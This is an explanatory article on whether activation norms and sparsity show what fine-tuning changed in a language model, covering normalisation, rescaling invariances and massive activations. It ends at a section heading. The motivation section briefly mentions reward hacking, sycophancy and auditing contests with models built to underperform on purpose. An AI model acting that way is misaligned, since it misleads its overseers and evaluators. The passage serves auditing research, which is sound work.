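# Activation size and sparsity as evidence of what fine-tuning changed

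## What is measured, and what is inferred from it

Activation statistics are numerical summaries of the values that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers often compare these statistics in a language model before and after fine-tuning, which is a further round of training. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, and the model after it is the fine-tuned model. When the values have grown, or when fewer of them are large, researchers tend to conclude that fine-tuning strengthened certain internal pathways, for instance, or made the model's processing more selective. The measurement is easy and seldom disputed, but the conclusion rests on several assumptions, most of which can fail without leaving any sign in the measured numbers.

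### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each token has a starting vector, called its embedding, which is stored in a learned table. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in many of these studies, each embedding has 4,096 entries.

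The embedding is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions. Its attention block mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, with weights that depend on the content. Its MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. For the residual stream $h$ at one position,

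$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')),$$

where the attention term also depends on the earlier positions. Unrolling this over all layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, shows that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that the blocks so far have added. The size of the vector therefore reflects all the earlier blocks at once, and a change in it does not point to any one of them.

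Inside the MLP, a matrix multiplies the incoming vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry of the result by itself, and a second matrix carries the outcome back to the residual stream. The entries in the middle are the MLP neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block's output as a sum over neurons,

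$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u,$$

in which $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is a learned vector that stays the same for every input. Many recent models use a gated version, where $n_u$ is the product of two numbers and only one of them has passed through the nonlinear function. The sum keeps its form.

The remaining piece is the normalisation. Modern transformers apply it before each block, and many use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for an older operation that also subtracted the mean. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

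$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\,g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}.$$

So a block never receives the raw residual stream, only a copy brought to a standard size. Researchers usually measure the raw one.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Asked for the capital of Italy, a model fresh from pretraining may well continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training data. The example comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training.

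Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, each pair labelled with the answer people preferred. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to those labels and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. A common algorithm is GRPO, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as sampling a group of answers to the same question and crediting each according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group.

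Developers usually run these stages in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint from the end of every stage. Olmo 3 Think went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. To see what reinforcement learning changed, one would compare the final checkpoint with the one before it, so the "base model" in that comparison can already answer questions. The stages are also short next to pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the team counts roughly nine days of post-training, compared with 47 days for everything earlier.

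Fine-tuning also varies in breadth. Turning a raw predictor into a chat assistant takes broad fine-tuning, on data that cover many topics and kinds of request. Narrow fine-tuning aims at a single topic or quirk. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on documents full of false facts about cake baking and others on risky financial advice. Safety researchers build such models to test their tools against a known answer. It is rather doubtful that results on these models carry over to chat training.

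### The statistics, worked through on four numbers

An activation vector $h$ has $d$ entries. Its activation norm, or L2 norm, is its Euclidean length. Its mean absolute value is the average size of its entries, ignoring sign. Activation sparsity is the fraction of entries whose size is below a threshold $\tau$. The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's vector minus the base model's, for the same input, layer and token position.

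Suppose the base model's activations at some position are $(4, 2, -2, 1)$, and after fine-tuning the same input produces $(8, 1, -4, 0)$.

| Statistic | Formula | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | $\lVert h \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$ | 5 | 9 |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lvert h_i \rvert$ | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Sparsity, $\tau = 1.5$ | share of entries with $\lvert h_i \rvert < \tau$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
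| Sparsity, $\tau = 3$ | same | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The activation difference is $\delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}} = (4, -1, -2, -1)$, with length $\sqrt{22} \approx 4.7$.

Even in this small case, the result depends on the measure. The norm rises by 80 per cent but the mean absolute value by only 44 per cent, because squaring gives the one large entry more weight. The vector becomes sparser under the lower threshold but less sparse under the higher one. The difference vector $\delta$ has a norm of 4.7, although the activation's norm rises by only 4. If training had rotated the vector without changing its length, the norm would have stayed at 5, but $\delta$ could still have been large.

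Zero is a natural threshold for models whose nonlinear function outputs exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average about 93 per cent of the feed-forward activations in one such model, the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, are zero, and that in a much smaller network the share rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during ordinary training. Many language models use smoother functions that rarely output an exact zero, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. The researcher also has to choose where in the model to measure, and a sparsity figure means little without its threshold and location. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) tabulates sparsity for pretrained and instruction-tuned models side by side, with separate figures for several points within the MLP.

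A study that averages over many inputs must also choose between the mean of the norms and the norm of the mean, and papers do not always say which they report. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the norm of their mean can be small even if every vector is long. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models, reports both measures. For its Llama-3.1-8B base on harmful examples, the norm of the mean is 144.4 and the mean of the norms is 146.4, close enough to show that the individual vectors are nearly parallel. Cancellation also affects averages of activation differences. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* averages these differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which keeps only the part of the change that the samples have in common.

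### Why compare a model with its earlier self

Fine-tuning produces much of a model's useful behaviour and some of its harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues give reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as harmful examples. Testing the finished model can miss such behaviour because, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out, an evaluation detects only what its designers thought to measure. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe two competitions that show how hard the search can be. In one, teams looked for 52 hidden biases in a model, and some failed even after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors examined five models, two built to underperform on certain tasks and three harmless decoys, and classified only one correctly. Seeing what the last round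 of training changed would give an auditor a place to start looking.

Model diffing studies what changed inside a model between two stages of training. Barez and colleagues define it as a search for features (internal representations of a concept) or circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) that only one of the models has, or that both have but use differently. Part of its appeal is that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand than a whole model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, reasoning that fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so its effects should be limited in scope. They add that there is still no conclusive evidence for the popular view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing abilities.

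By that definition, comparing norms barely counts as model diffing, since it identifies no features or circuits. But it requires only one run of each model over some text, with no labelled examples and no auxiliary network to train, and it gives a number for every layer that fits on a single plot.

In the sum over neurons above, doubling $n_u$ doubles what neuron $u$ adds to the residual stream, so within one model, a larger activation of the same neuron means a larger contribution. This may not hold when comparing two models, because fine-tuning may have changed $w_u$ and every later weight that acts on the result.

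### The argument and its five premises

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They found higher "activation intensity" afterwards and inferred that "more internal pathways are engaged and their signals become stronger". Unlike a norm, their statistic multiplies each component's output by the gradient of the loss (a measure of how sensitive the loss is to that output) before averaging the sizes of the results over all connections. For the DeepSeek-Math model on the MATH problem set, the figure rose by 4 to 19 per cent, depending on how much of each answer they analysed. But on a second problem set, College Math, it fell slightly for the same model in three of the four settings.

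Papers seldom write the reasoning out in full. Written out, it starts from the observation that some statistic is larger in the fine-tuned model than in the base, and it ends with the claim that the training content caused the model to rely more on whatever the statistic measures. (For sparsity the claim is usually that processing became more selective.) Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

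1. A unit of activation means the same in both models.
2. The statistic summarises the whole vector, not a few entries.
3. The number does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.
4. The difference comes from the training content in question, not from the inputs or from training as such.
5. Later computation makes more use of what is larger.

If a premise is false, the statistic gives no support for the conclusion, which may still be true but needs other evidence. Some uses of these statistics need none of the five premises. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) use 24 measurements to predict how well a fine-tuning run will turn out. One is the sparsity of the gradients in a short trial run, which they interpret as a sign of "under-utilized capacity". The predictor can work well even if that interpretation is wrong, but an explanation of what training did depends on interpreting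 the statistic correctly.

Normalisation casts doubt on the premise that the two models' activations share the same units. In the toy example, RMSNorm divides the base vector by 2.5 and the fine-tuned vector by 4.5, so with all gains at 1 the next block receives two vectors of length 2. The growth from 5 to 9 is lost on that path, and only the change in proportions remains. Minder and colleagues found larger norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base, which by itself could reflect either stronger representations or only a larger overall scale.

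A vector's norm is computed from all its entries, but a few large ones can account for most of it. In the toy fine-tuned vector, the first entry contributes 64 of the 81 units of squared length. In real transformers, a handful of coordinates among thousands can dominate in the same way.

Rotating the axes can change an activation vector's sparsity but not its norm. For example, rotating $(4, 2, -2, 1)$ can give $(5, 0, 0, 0)$, which has the same length but three times the sparsity at a threshold of 1.5. Whether this matters depends on where one measures. Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a nonlinear function acting entry by entry singles out the neuron axes from all others, so counting small entries is reasonable among MLP neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on it directly.

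The inputs that Zhang and colleagues used also bear on the fourth premise. They kept only questions that both models had answered correctly and matched the answers for length, which is more care than many studies take. Yet each model still processed its own answer, so the two sets of activations come from different text. Training itself can also change a statistic, whatever the data were about. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) finds that studies of this kind usually omit two comparisons: the same statistic on the base model, and the spread between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

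Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the last premise, that size tracks use, in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a direct response to Zhang and colleagues. A component contributes to the result only through the part of its output that affects the final prediction, and that part may be small even when the activation vector is long. Tan, Wang and colleagues prove that in some networks the components' influence on the training gain is not proportional to their activation size. The largest components could still be the most influential ones, however, and the proof does not show how common such networks are among trained models. The gradient in Zhang and colleagues' statistic partly measures influence, but on the probability the model assigns to its own answer rather than on the improvement from training. Testing use directly requires an intervention, such as putting one model's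 activation into the other and checking whether the output changes.

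## Norm growth and changes of scale

The first premise of comparing activation sizes is that a given size means the same thing in the base model and the fine-tuned one. This is not guaranteed in most transformers, because training could lengthen every residual vector by any factor without changing any output. Norms alone cannot distinguish this rescaling from a change that affects the outputs.

### Rescaling the whole stream

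Take a pre-norm transformer, which normalises the input to each block but not the residual stream itself. Choose a positive constant $c$. Multiply every embedding by $c$, and do the same to the last matrix of every attention and MLP block (and to its bias, if it has one), so that each block writes $c$ times as much for the same input. Then:

1. The stream starts at $c\,h_0$ instead of $h_0$.
2. The root-mean-square size of $c\,h_0$ is $c$ times that of $h_0$, so the constant cancels: $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(c\,h_0) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_0)$. The first block receives the same input as before.
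3. Everything inside the block, attention weights included, comes out as before, and only the write is larger. The stream becomes $c\,h_0 + c\,F(\mathrm{Norm}(h_0)) = c\,h_1$.
4. The same steps apply to every later block, so the stream ends at $c\,h_L$. One last normalisation removes $c$ before the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits (a score for each possible next token). The logits do not change.

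Suppose the stream is $(4, 2, -2, 1)$, with norm 5, and a block adds $(0, 2, 0, -1)$. The result is $(4, 4, -2, 0)$, with norm 6. With $c = 3$, the stream is $(12, 6, -6, 3)$, the block adds $(0, 6, 0, -3)$, and the norms are 15 and 18. In both models the block receives $(1.6, 0.8, -0.8, 0.4)$ after normalization, taking all gains as 1. The activation difference is also misleading here. It equals $(c-1)h$, so at $c = 3$ it is twice as long as the base activation, even though the two models behave identically.

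Real implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$, often around $10^{-5}$, to the mean square before taking the root, which makes the cancellation approximate. With a mean square of 6.25 the error is below one part in a million, so it matters only for tiny activations. Some models use the same table for embedding and unembedding, so multiplying it by $c$ would also multiply the logits by $c$, unless the final normalisation's gain is divided by $c$. Other models, such as Gemma 2, also normalise each block's output. Enlarging the output matrix has no effect in these models, but multiplying the gain of the output normalisation by $c$ scales the block's output by $c$.

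The two models would differ if training continued. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that the derivative of the normalisation contains a factor of about one over the root-mean-square size, so gradients reaching a stream three times as large are a third of the size. The "activation intensity" statistic of Zhang, Hao and colleagues multiplies a component's output by a gradient. If the gradient is taken with respect to the residual stream, a uniform change of scale by $c$ multiplies the output by $c$ and divides the gradient by $c$, so the statistic does not change.

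None of this shows that fine-tuning rescales the residual stream, and training probably never multiplies every activation by exactly the same constant. But drift toward uniform rescaling doesn't reduce accuracy, so it could account for any share of a measured rise in norm.

### Rescaling single neurons

MLP neurons have a similar freedom, one neuron at a time. In a gated MLP, one of the two factors of $n_u$ is a plain linear term, the output of a matrix called the up-projection. Multiply neuron $u$'s row of the up-projection by $c$ and $n_u$ becomes $c\,n_u$. Divide its output vector $w_u$ (its column of the down-projection) by $c$, and the contribution is what it was:

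$$(c\,n_u)\left(\tfrac{1}{c}\,w_u\right) = n_u\,w_u.$$

Suppose four neurons have activations $(2.0, 0.8, -0.6, 0.3)$ and the researcher counts a neuron as inactive if its activation has an absolute value below 1. Three of the four are then inactive, so the sparsity is 0.75. Doubling the second and third activations and halving those neurons' output vectors changes the activations to $(2.0, 1.6, -1.2, 0.3)$ and lowers the sparsity to 0.25. The MLP still writes the same vector to the residual stream, but the drop in sparsity would usually be read as a sign that its processing has become far less selective.

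Setting the threshold relative to the layer's average size would cancel a factor common to all neurons, but not factors that differ from neuron to neuron, as they do here. If the model's nonlinear function outputs true zeros, rescaling does not affect the share of zeros, because zero times $c$ is still zero. It can change a count based on a cut-off of 1 or 0.1. Multiplying each activation by the length of $w_u$ also works, because the product measures what the neuron writes, regardless of the scale on which the activation is stored.

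### Growth over depth

Even within one model, an activation of a given size matters more at some layers than at others. Interpretability researchers reported in 2023 that the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer on average. Over 48 layers this compounds to $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$. Every block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a write's relative size matters, and a write of fixed size is about eight times smaller relative to the stream at the end than at the start.

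The explanation proposed at the time was that a block can more easily write new content slightly larger than the old, so that the old fades in proportion, than erase the old content. To erase a vector $v$ from the stream, a block must write $-v$ at the right size, but its input has already been normalised, so it has no direct information about how large $v$ is in the raw stream. Some evidence supports this explanation. The attention weights of GPT2-XL grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and for layers 30 to 43 the MLP outputs grow at that rate even on random inputs of standard size, so at least part of the growth is built into the weights. The reason training produces this growth was still a guess. In some other models the norm falls over part of the depth, so cancellation must be possible. Perhaps those models can predict the scale well enough to subtract.

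Theory allows such variety. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, in a pre-norm transformer trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the mean absolute activation after $D$ blocks is at most a constant times $(1 + C)^D$, where $C$ depends on the strength of the penalty. This upper bound allows exponential growth but does not require it.

Many designers regard the growth as a defect because it dilutes the contribution of later blocks. They have tried shrinking each block's input with depth, normalising each block's output, and replacing the plain running sum with a learned combination of earlier layers. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, take the opposite view. In 16 pretrained models they found that the normalisation gains also grow and rotate with depth, which they interpret as a code for the layer's position. They then trained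 models in which a simple function of depth sets the gains on each block's input and output. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times that of the standard design, yet the new design matched the standard 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. A very large stream is therefore not necessarily a sign of waste, whether or not the gains encode depth.

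### Comparing layers, and comparing inputs

Because activations grow with depth, comparing layers in raw units can produce a spurious finding. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, documents such a case in his own method. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones ("She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman"). He then added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that brought a probe's accuracy below 60 per cent. In raw units, late layers of OLMo-2 1B tolerated roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that late layers hold the distinction more robustly.

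But the typical activation also grows about eightfold between early and late layers, so noise of a fixed size is about eight times larger relative to early activations than to late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to each layer's root-mean-square size, the ratio fell to about 2. Some of the gradient across layers may be real, but most of it came from the growth in activation size.

He recommends raw noise levels for comparisons within a layer, where he takes the scale as fixed, and scaled levels across layers. In one experiment that tests this advice, he fine-tuned the model on three sets of text with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. Probes on the three models peaked at nearly the same accuracy, between 0.74 and 0.75. However, the model trained on bare moral statements had a mean noise tolerance of 5.63, against 6.94 and 7.38 for the two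 trained on natural text. This compares the same layers across different models, and nothing in the design of a transformer keeps layer 10 at the same scale through three different fine-tunes. A smaller residual stream would also lower the tolerance. The result may well hold up, but it should be reported with each model's activation size.

Across inputs, by contrast, the norm at a given layer is remarkably steady. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the residual stream at the last token of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. After dividing by each layer's mean, they found that the norms had a standard deviation of only 2.5 to 7.3 per cent of the mean in the four models they studied. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports a similar thin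 shell in eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and concludes from interventions that direction drives behaviour and magnitude does not. Part of his explanation is that normalisation at every layer constrains the norm. That seems too quick for pre-norm models, where the normalisation acts on a copy, but the measured concentration does not depend on the explanation. (First tokens are a large exception, because of massive activations.)

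Because activation norms vary little across inputs, comparing them between models is more likely to mislead. If their standard deviation is 5 per cent of the mean, a uniform rescaling of 10 per cent moves the mean by two standard deviations. A significance test would easily and correctly detect this shift, even though the model's behaviour would be unchanged.

### Larger norms after chat training

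The chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger norms than its base. Minder and colleagues compared the two models at a middle layer using a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that gives each concept one direction per model. Concepts common to both models were larger in the chat model, as shown by a shift in the dictionary's decoder norms. At least part of the rise in the overall norm is therefore not evidence of new chat-specific content. RMSNorm would cancel the amplification if it were uniform, but the shift does not establish that it was. If some concepts grew more than others, later layers would receive a different mixture.

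A change of scale can also distort the results of tools trained on the base model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on a single model's activations and rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of learned directions, or latents. In a common design, a latent switches on when its match with the activation exceeds a fixed threshold. If the match is 0.8 and the threshold is 1, multiplying the activation by 1.5 raises the match to 1.2, so the latent switches on although the activation's direction has not changed. Larger activations therefore tend to switch on more latents, and a researcher counting them would conclude that the chat model's activations had become less sparse.

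How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked surprisingly well on the chat versions, except on the under 1 per cent of tokens with unusually large norms. The transfer failed altogether on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where the base dictionary used about 219 latents per token on the chat model, compared with 39 on the base model. A larger activation scale would also raise this count, but Kissane and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the weights of this pair differ by an unusual amount. To fix the errors on large-norm tokens in Mistral, they trained the base dictionary further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations. This worked, but it let the directions and thresholds adapt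 together, so it does not isolate the effect of scale. A cleaner test would be to multiply the chat activations by the ratio of the two models' average norms and leave the dictionary unchanged.

### Large norms read as redundancy

Some researchers draw conclusions from the size of late-layer activations directly. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving is Often Sudden*, propose a way of improving a trained model without further training, which they call Enlightenment. For vision-language models, which take images as well as text, it multiplies everything the blocks write by a constant $\eta$, usually 0.5:

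$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \eta\,F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)).$$

They justify the method by pointing to the norm's growth from 47 to 371 over 28 layers, which they take as a sign that the deep layers "accumulate redundant information". Halving the writes reduced norms by 5 to 10 per cent in the first three layers and by 40 to 47 per cent in the last eight. They present this as confirmation that the method suppresses the excess where it is largest.

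The fall in norm can be explained differently, as a change of scale. Dividing the equation by $\eta$ and writing $y = x/\eta$ gives $y_{\ell+1} = y_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(y_\ell))$, because normalisation is unaffected by scale. This is the original model with a starting vector of $x_0/\eta$. Halving every write is therefore equivalent, up to $\epsilon$, to doubling the embeddings and leaving the layers unchanged. The norm falls by nearly half in late layers because the stream there consists mostly of what the blocks have written, and it would do so whether those writes were redundant or indispensable.

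Their own ablations also count against redundancy. On Qwen2-VL-7B, with accuracy on the image-question benchmark MMBench as the measure:

| What is halved | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.67 |
| Writes of early layers only | 69.00 |
| Writes of middle layers only | 76.33 |
| Writes of late layers only | 74.33 |
| Attention writes only, all layers | 63.67 |
| MLP writes only, all layers | 56.33 |
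| All writes | 84.00 |

Halving the output of the late layers lowered the score by seven points, though it should have been harmless if those layers mainly added surplus. On a benchmark of diagrams, it did more damage than halving any other set of layers tested. Liao and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP outputs form a coupled system. Algebraically, this may be because halving only some outputs changes their proportions to one another, while halving all of them changes only the relative weight of the embeddings.

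The improvement from halving everything may not be reliable, because the unmodified model scores 79.33 in the main comparison and 81.67 in the ablations, a gap as large as the gain in the table. If it is reliable, it needs some other explanation. In a text-only model, the same halving lowered accuracy on a sentiment task from 90.7 to 89.5 per cent.

### When the norm does matter

The derivation covers only growth that is the same in every direction, so it does not show that models never use the norm. Growth in one direction can have an effect precisely because of normalisation.

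Suppose the stream just before the final normalisation is $(4, 2, -2, 1)$, and two candidate tokens have logits equal to three times the first and second normalised entries. The logits are 4.8 and 2.4, so between the two candidates the first has a probability of about 92 per cent. Suppose also that the unembedding gives the fourth entry zero weight. If a neuron adds 4 to that entry, the stream becomes $(4, 2, -2, 5)$ and its norm rises from 5 to 7. The normalised first and second entries shrink to 5/7 of their previous values, and the probability drops to about 85 per cent, though the ranking is unchanged. If uniform scaling had raised the norm from 5 to 7, the probability would have stayed at 92 per cent.

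Trained models contain neurons that work this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer. (Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.) These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely into directions that hardly affect the unembedding's output. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed a lot for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor was frozen. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

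Entropy neurons seem to guard against overconfidence. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about what comes next when a passage repeats an earlier one. When one entropy neuron's activation was kept from rising above its earlier average during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models' layer normalisation with a constant, one normalisation at a time, fine-tuning as they went. The models still predicted text nearly as well. But in GPT-2 Medium the confidence neurons stopped having any effect, and the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which made the model overconfident. The team suspects that losing these neurons explains only part of the change.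 The confidence neurons also weakened in a control copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with normalisation intact, which the team attributes to its training settings. Fine-tuning can evidently alter a mechanism that works through the norm without being intended to.

### What survives normalisation

One can test any proposed statistic by applying each of the two kinds of rescaling to the fine-tuned model and checking whether the statistic changes.

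| Statistic | Whole stream times $c$ | One neuron times $c$, its output vector divided by $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the residual stream | changes | unchanged |
| Length of the activation difference | changes | unchanged |
| Angle between the two models' residual vectors | unchanged | unchanged |
| MLP neurons below a fixed non-zero threshold | unchanged | can change |
| MLP neurons at exactly zero | unchanged | unchanged |
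| Size of a neuron's write, $\lvert n_u\rvert\,\lVert w_u\rVert$ | changes | unchanged |
| That write divided by the norm of the stream | unchanged | unchanged |

The normalised vectors are safe to compare only before the gain is applied, because training could double one gain and halve every weight that multiplies the corresponding coordinate, again with no effect on the outputs. Stolfo and colleagues remove this ambiguity in the standard way, by merging the gains into the matrices that follow.

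Angles and ratios are thus better evidence than raw lengths, but dividing by the norm removes information about how large the next write will be relative to the stream. Suppose that at some layer the base model's stream is $(4, 2, -2, 1)$ and the fine-tuned model's is exactly twice that, while the next block writes $(0, 2, 0, -1)$ in both. The angle between the two streams is zero, and they are identical after normalisation. Yet one block later the base model has $(4, 4, -2, 0)$, with its first two entries tied, and the fine-tuned model has $(8, 6, -4, 1)$, with the first clearly ahead. If those entries stand for two candidate answers, the models now disagree. An experiment in *SiameseNorm* (2026) deliberately changed this balance by raising the size of the initial vector from about 2 to about 45. The norms of the early layers became more even, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error,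 rose by 0.4.

A careful comparison includes both the angle between the two models' activations and the ratio of their norms at each layer, along with a check of whether what later layers write to the residual stream grew by the same ratio. If it did, the larger norm is only a change of scale. Otherwise, the balance between earlier and later content has shifted, and finding out whether that affects behaviour requires comparing the models' outputs.

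## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In many language models, a few of an activation vector's thousands of coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical one. The second premise then fails, because the norm no longer summarises the whole vector. Comparing angles instead of lengths avoids the problem of scale, but a single coordinate this large can determine the angle as well as the length.

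A vector with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, might have 4,095 entries equal to 1 and one equal to 1,000. Its norm would be $\sqrt{4095 + 1000^2} \approx 1002$, and the large entry would account for 99.6 per cent of the squared norm. The table shows three changes that fine-tuning might make to this vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the old vector and the new one, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

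| Change | Norm | Mean absolute value | Length of the activation difference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ordinary entry doubles | +0.6% | +80% | 64 | 0.998 |
| The large entry grows by 5% | +5% | +1% | 50 | above 0.999 |
| Every ordinary entry changes sign | 0 | 0 | 128 | 0.99 |

A 5 per cent drift in the massive coordinate changes the norm about eight times as much as doubling all the others. Reversing the sign of the other 4,095 entries leaves the norm unchanged and the cosine similarity at 0.99, which most readers would take as proof that nothing had changed. The activation difference is a better measure because subtraction cancels whatever stayed constant, but the 5 per cent drift still produces a difference almost as long as the doubling does.

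### Two kinds of outlier

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguished massive activations from outlier dimensions in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is a single number, at one token and one coordinate. They loosely defined it as having a size that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer's output. An outlier dimension, which they call an outlier feature, is a coordinate that is large at many tokens. They identified these with a criterion from earlier work on compressing models, which requires the coordinate to exceed 6 in size at more than 25 per cent of layers and 6 per cent of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences.

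LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them carries massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and they occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

That value also varies little between texts. Across 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 per cent. So the 5 per cent drift in the table is no larger than this coordinate's ordinary variation between inputs.

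Massive activations also distort averages over tokens. The two at the first token in LLaMA2-7B give that token a norm of nearly 3,000. An ordinary token has a median entry of about 0.2, so its norm is probably between 20 and 30. In a 100-token text, the first token would then contribute at least as much to the mean norm as the other 99 together.

### The range across models

The largest activation differs by orders of magnitude between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports maxima near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2 7B, where the values had grown gradually. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 more recent checkpoints, each run on 5,000 long text samples. The peaks range from a little over 100 in two Qwen3.5 models to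 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Parameter count explains little of this variation. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters peaks at 35,328, while one with 30 billion, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, peaks at 1,512.

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tokens. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B, but Li and Subramani read activations only at the words they were studying, so they probably missed the position that carries the spike. The low figure for OLMo-2 looks real, because Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues also found no massive activations in that model (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025). They report that Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models have massive activations only when the text begins with a special start marker. If a researcher gives the chat version its usual formatted prompt and the base version plain text without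 the marker, the two could therefore show an enormous difference that has nothing to do with training.

Whether an activation counts as massive also depends on which values the median is taken over. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 20 of the 24 checkpoints pass the 2024 criterion of Sun and colleagues, but Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak of 7,968. Chen and colleagues divide that peak by the median of the same token's coordinates, 13.9, which gives a ratio of about 570. Sun and colleagues took the median over all tokens. About 90 per cent of all the values in that layer are below 1.4, so the median is too, and the same activation would easily pass under the original definition.

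### Cosine similarity and CKA

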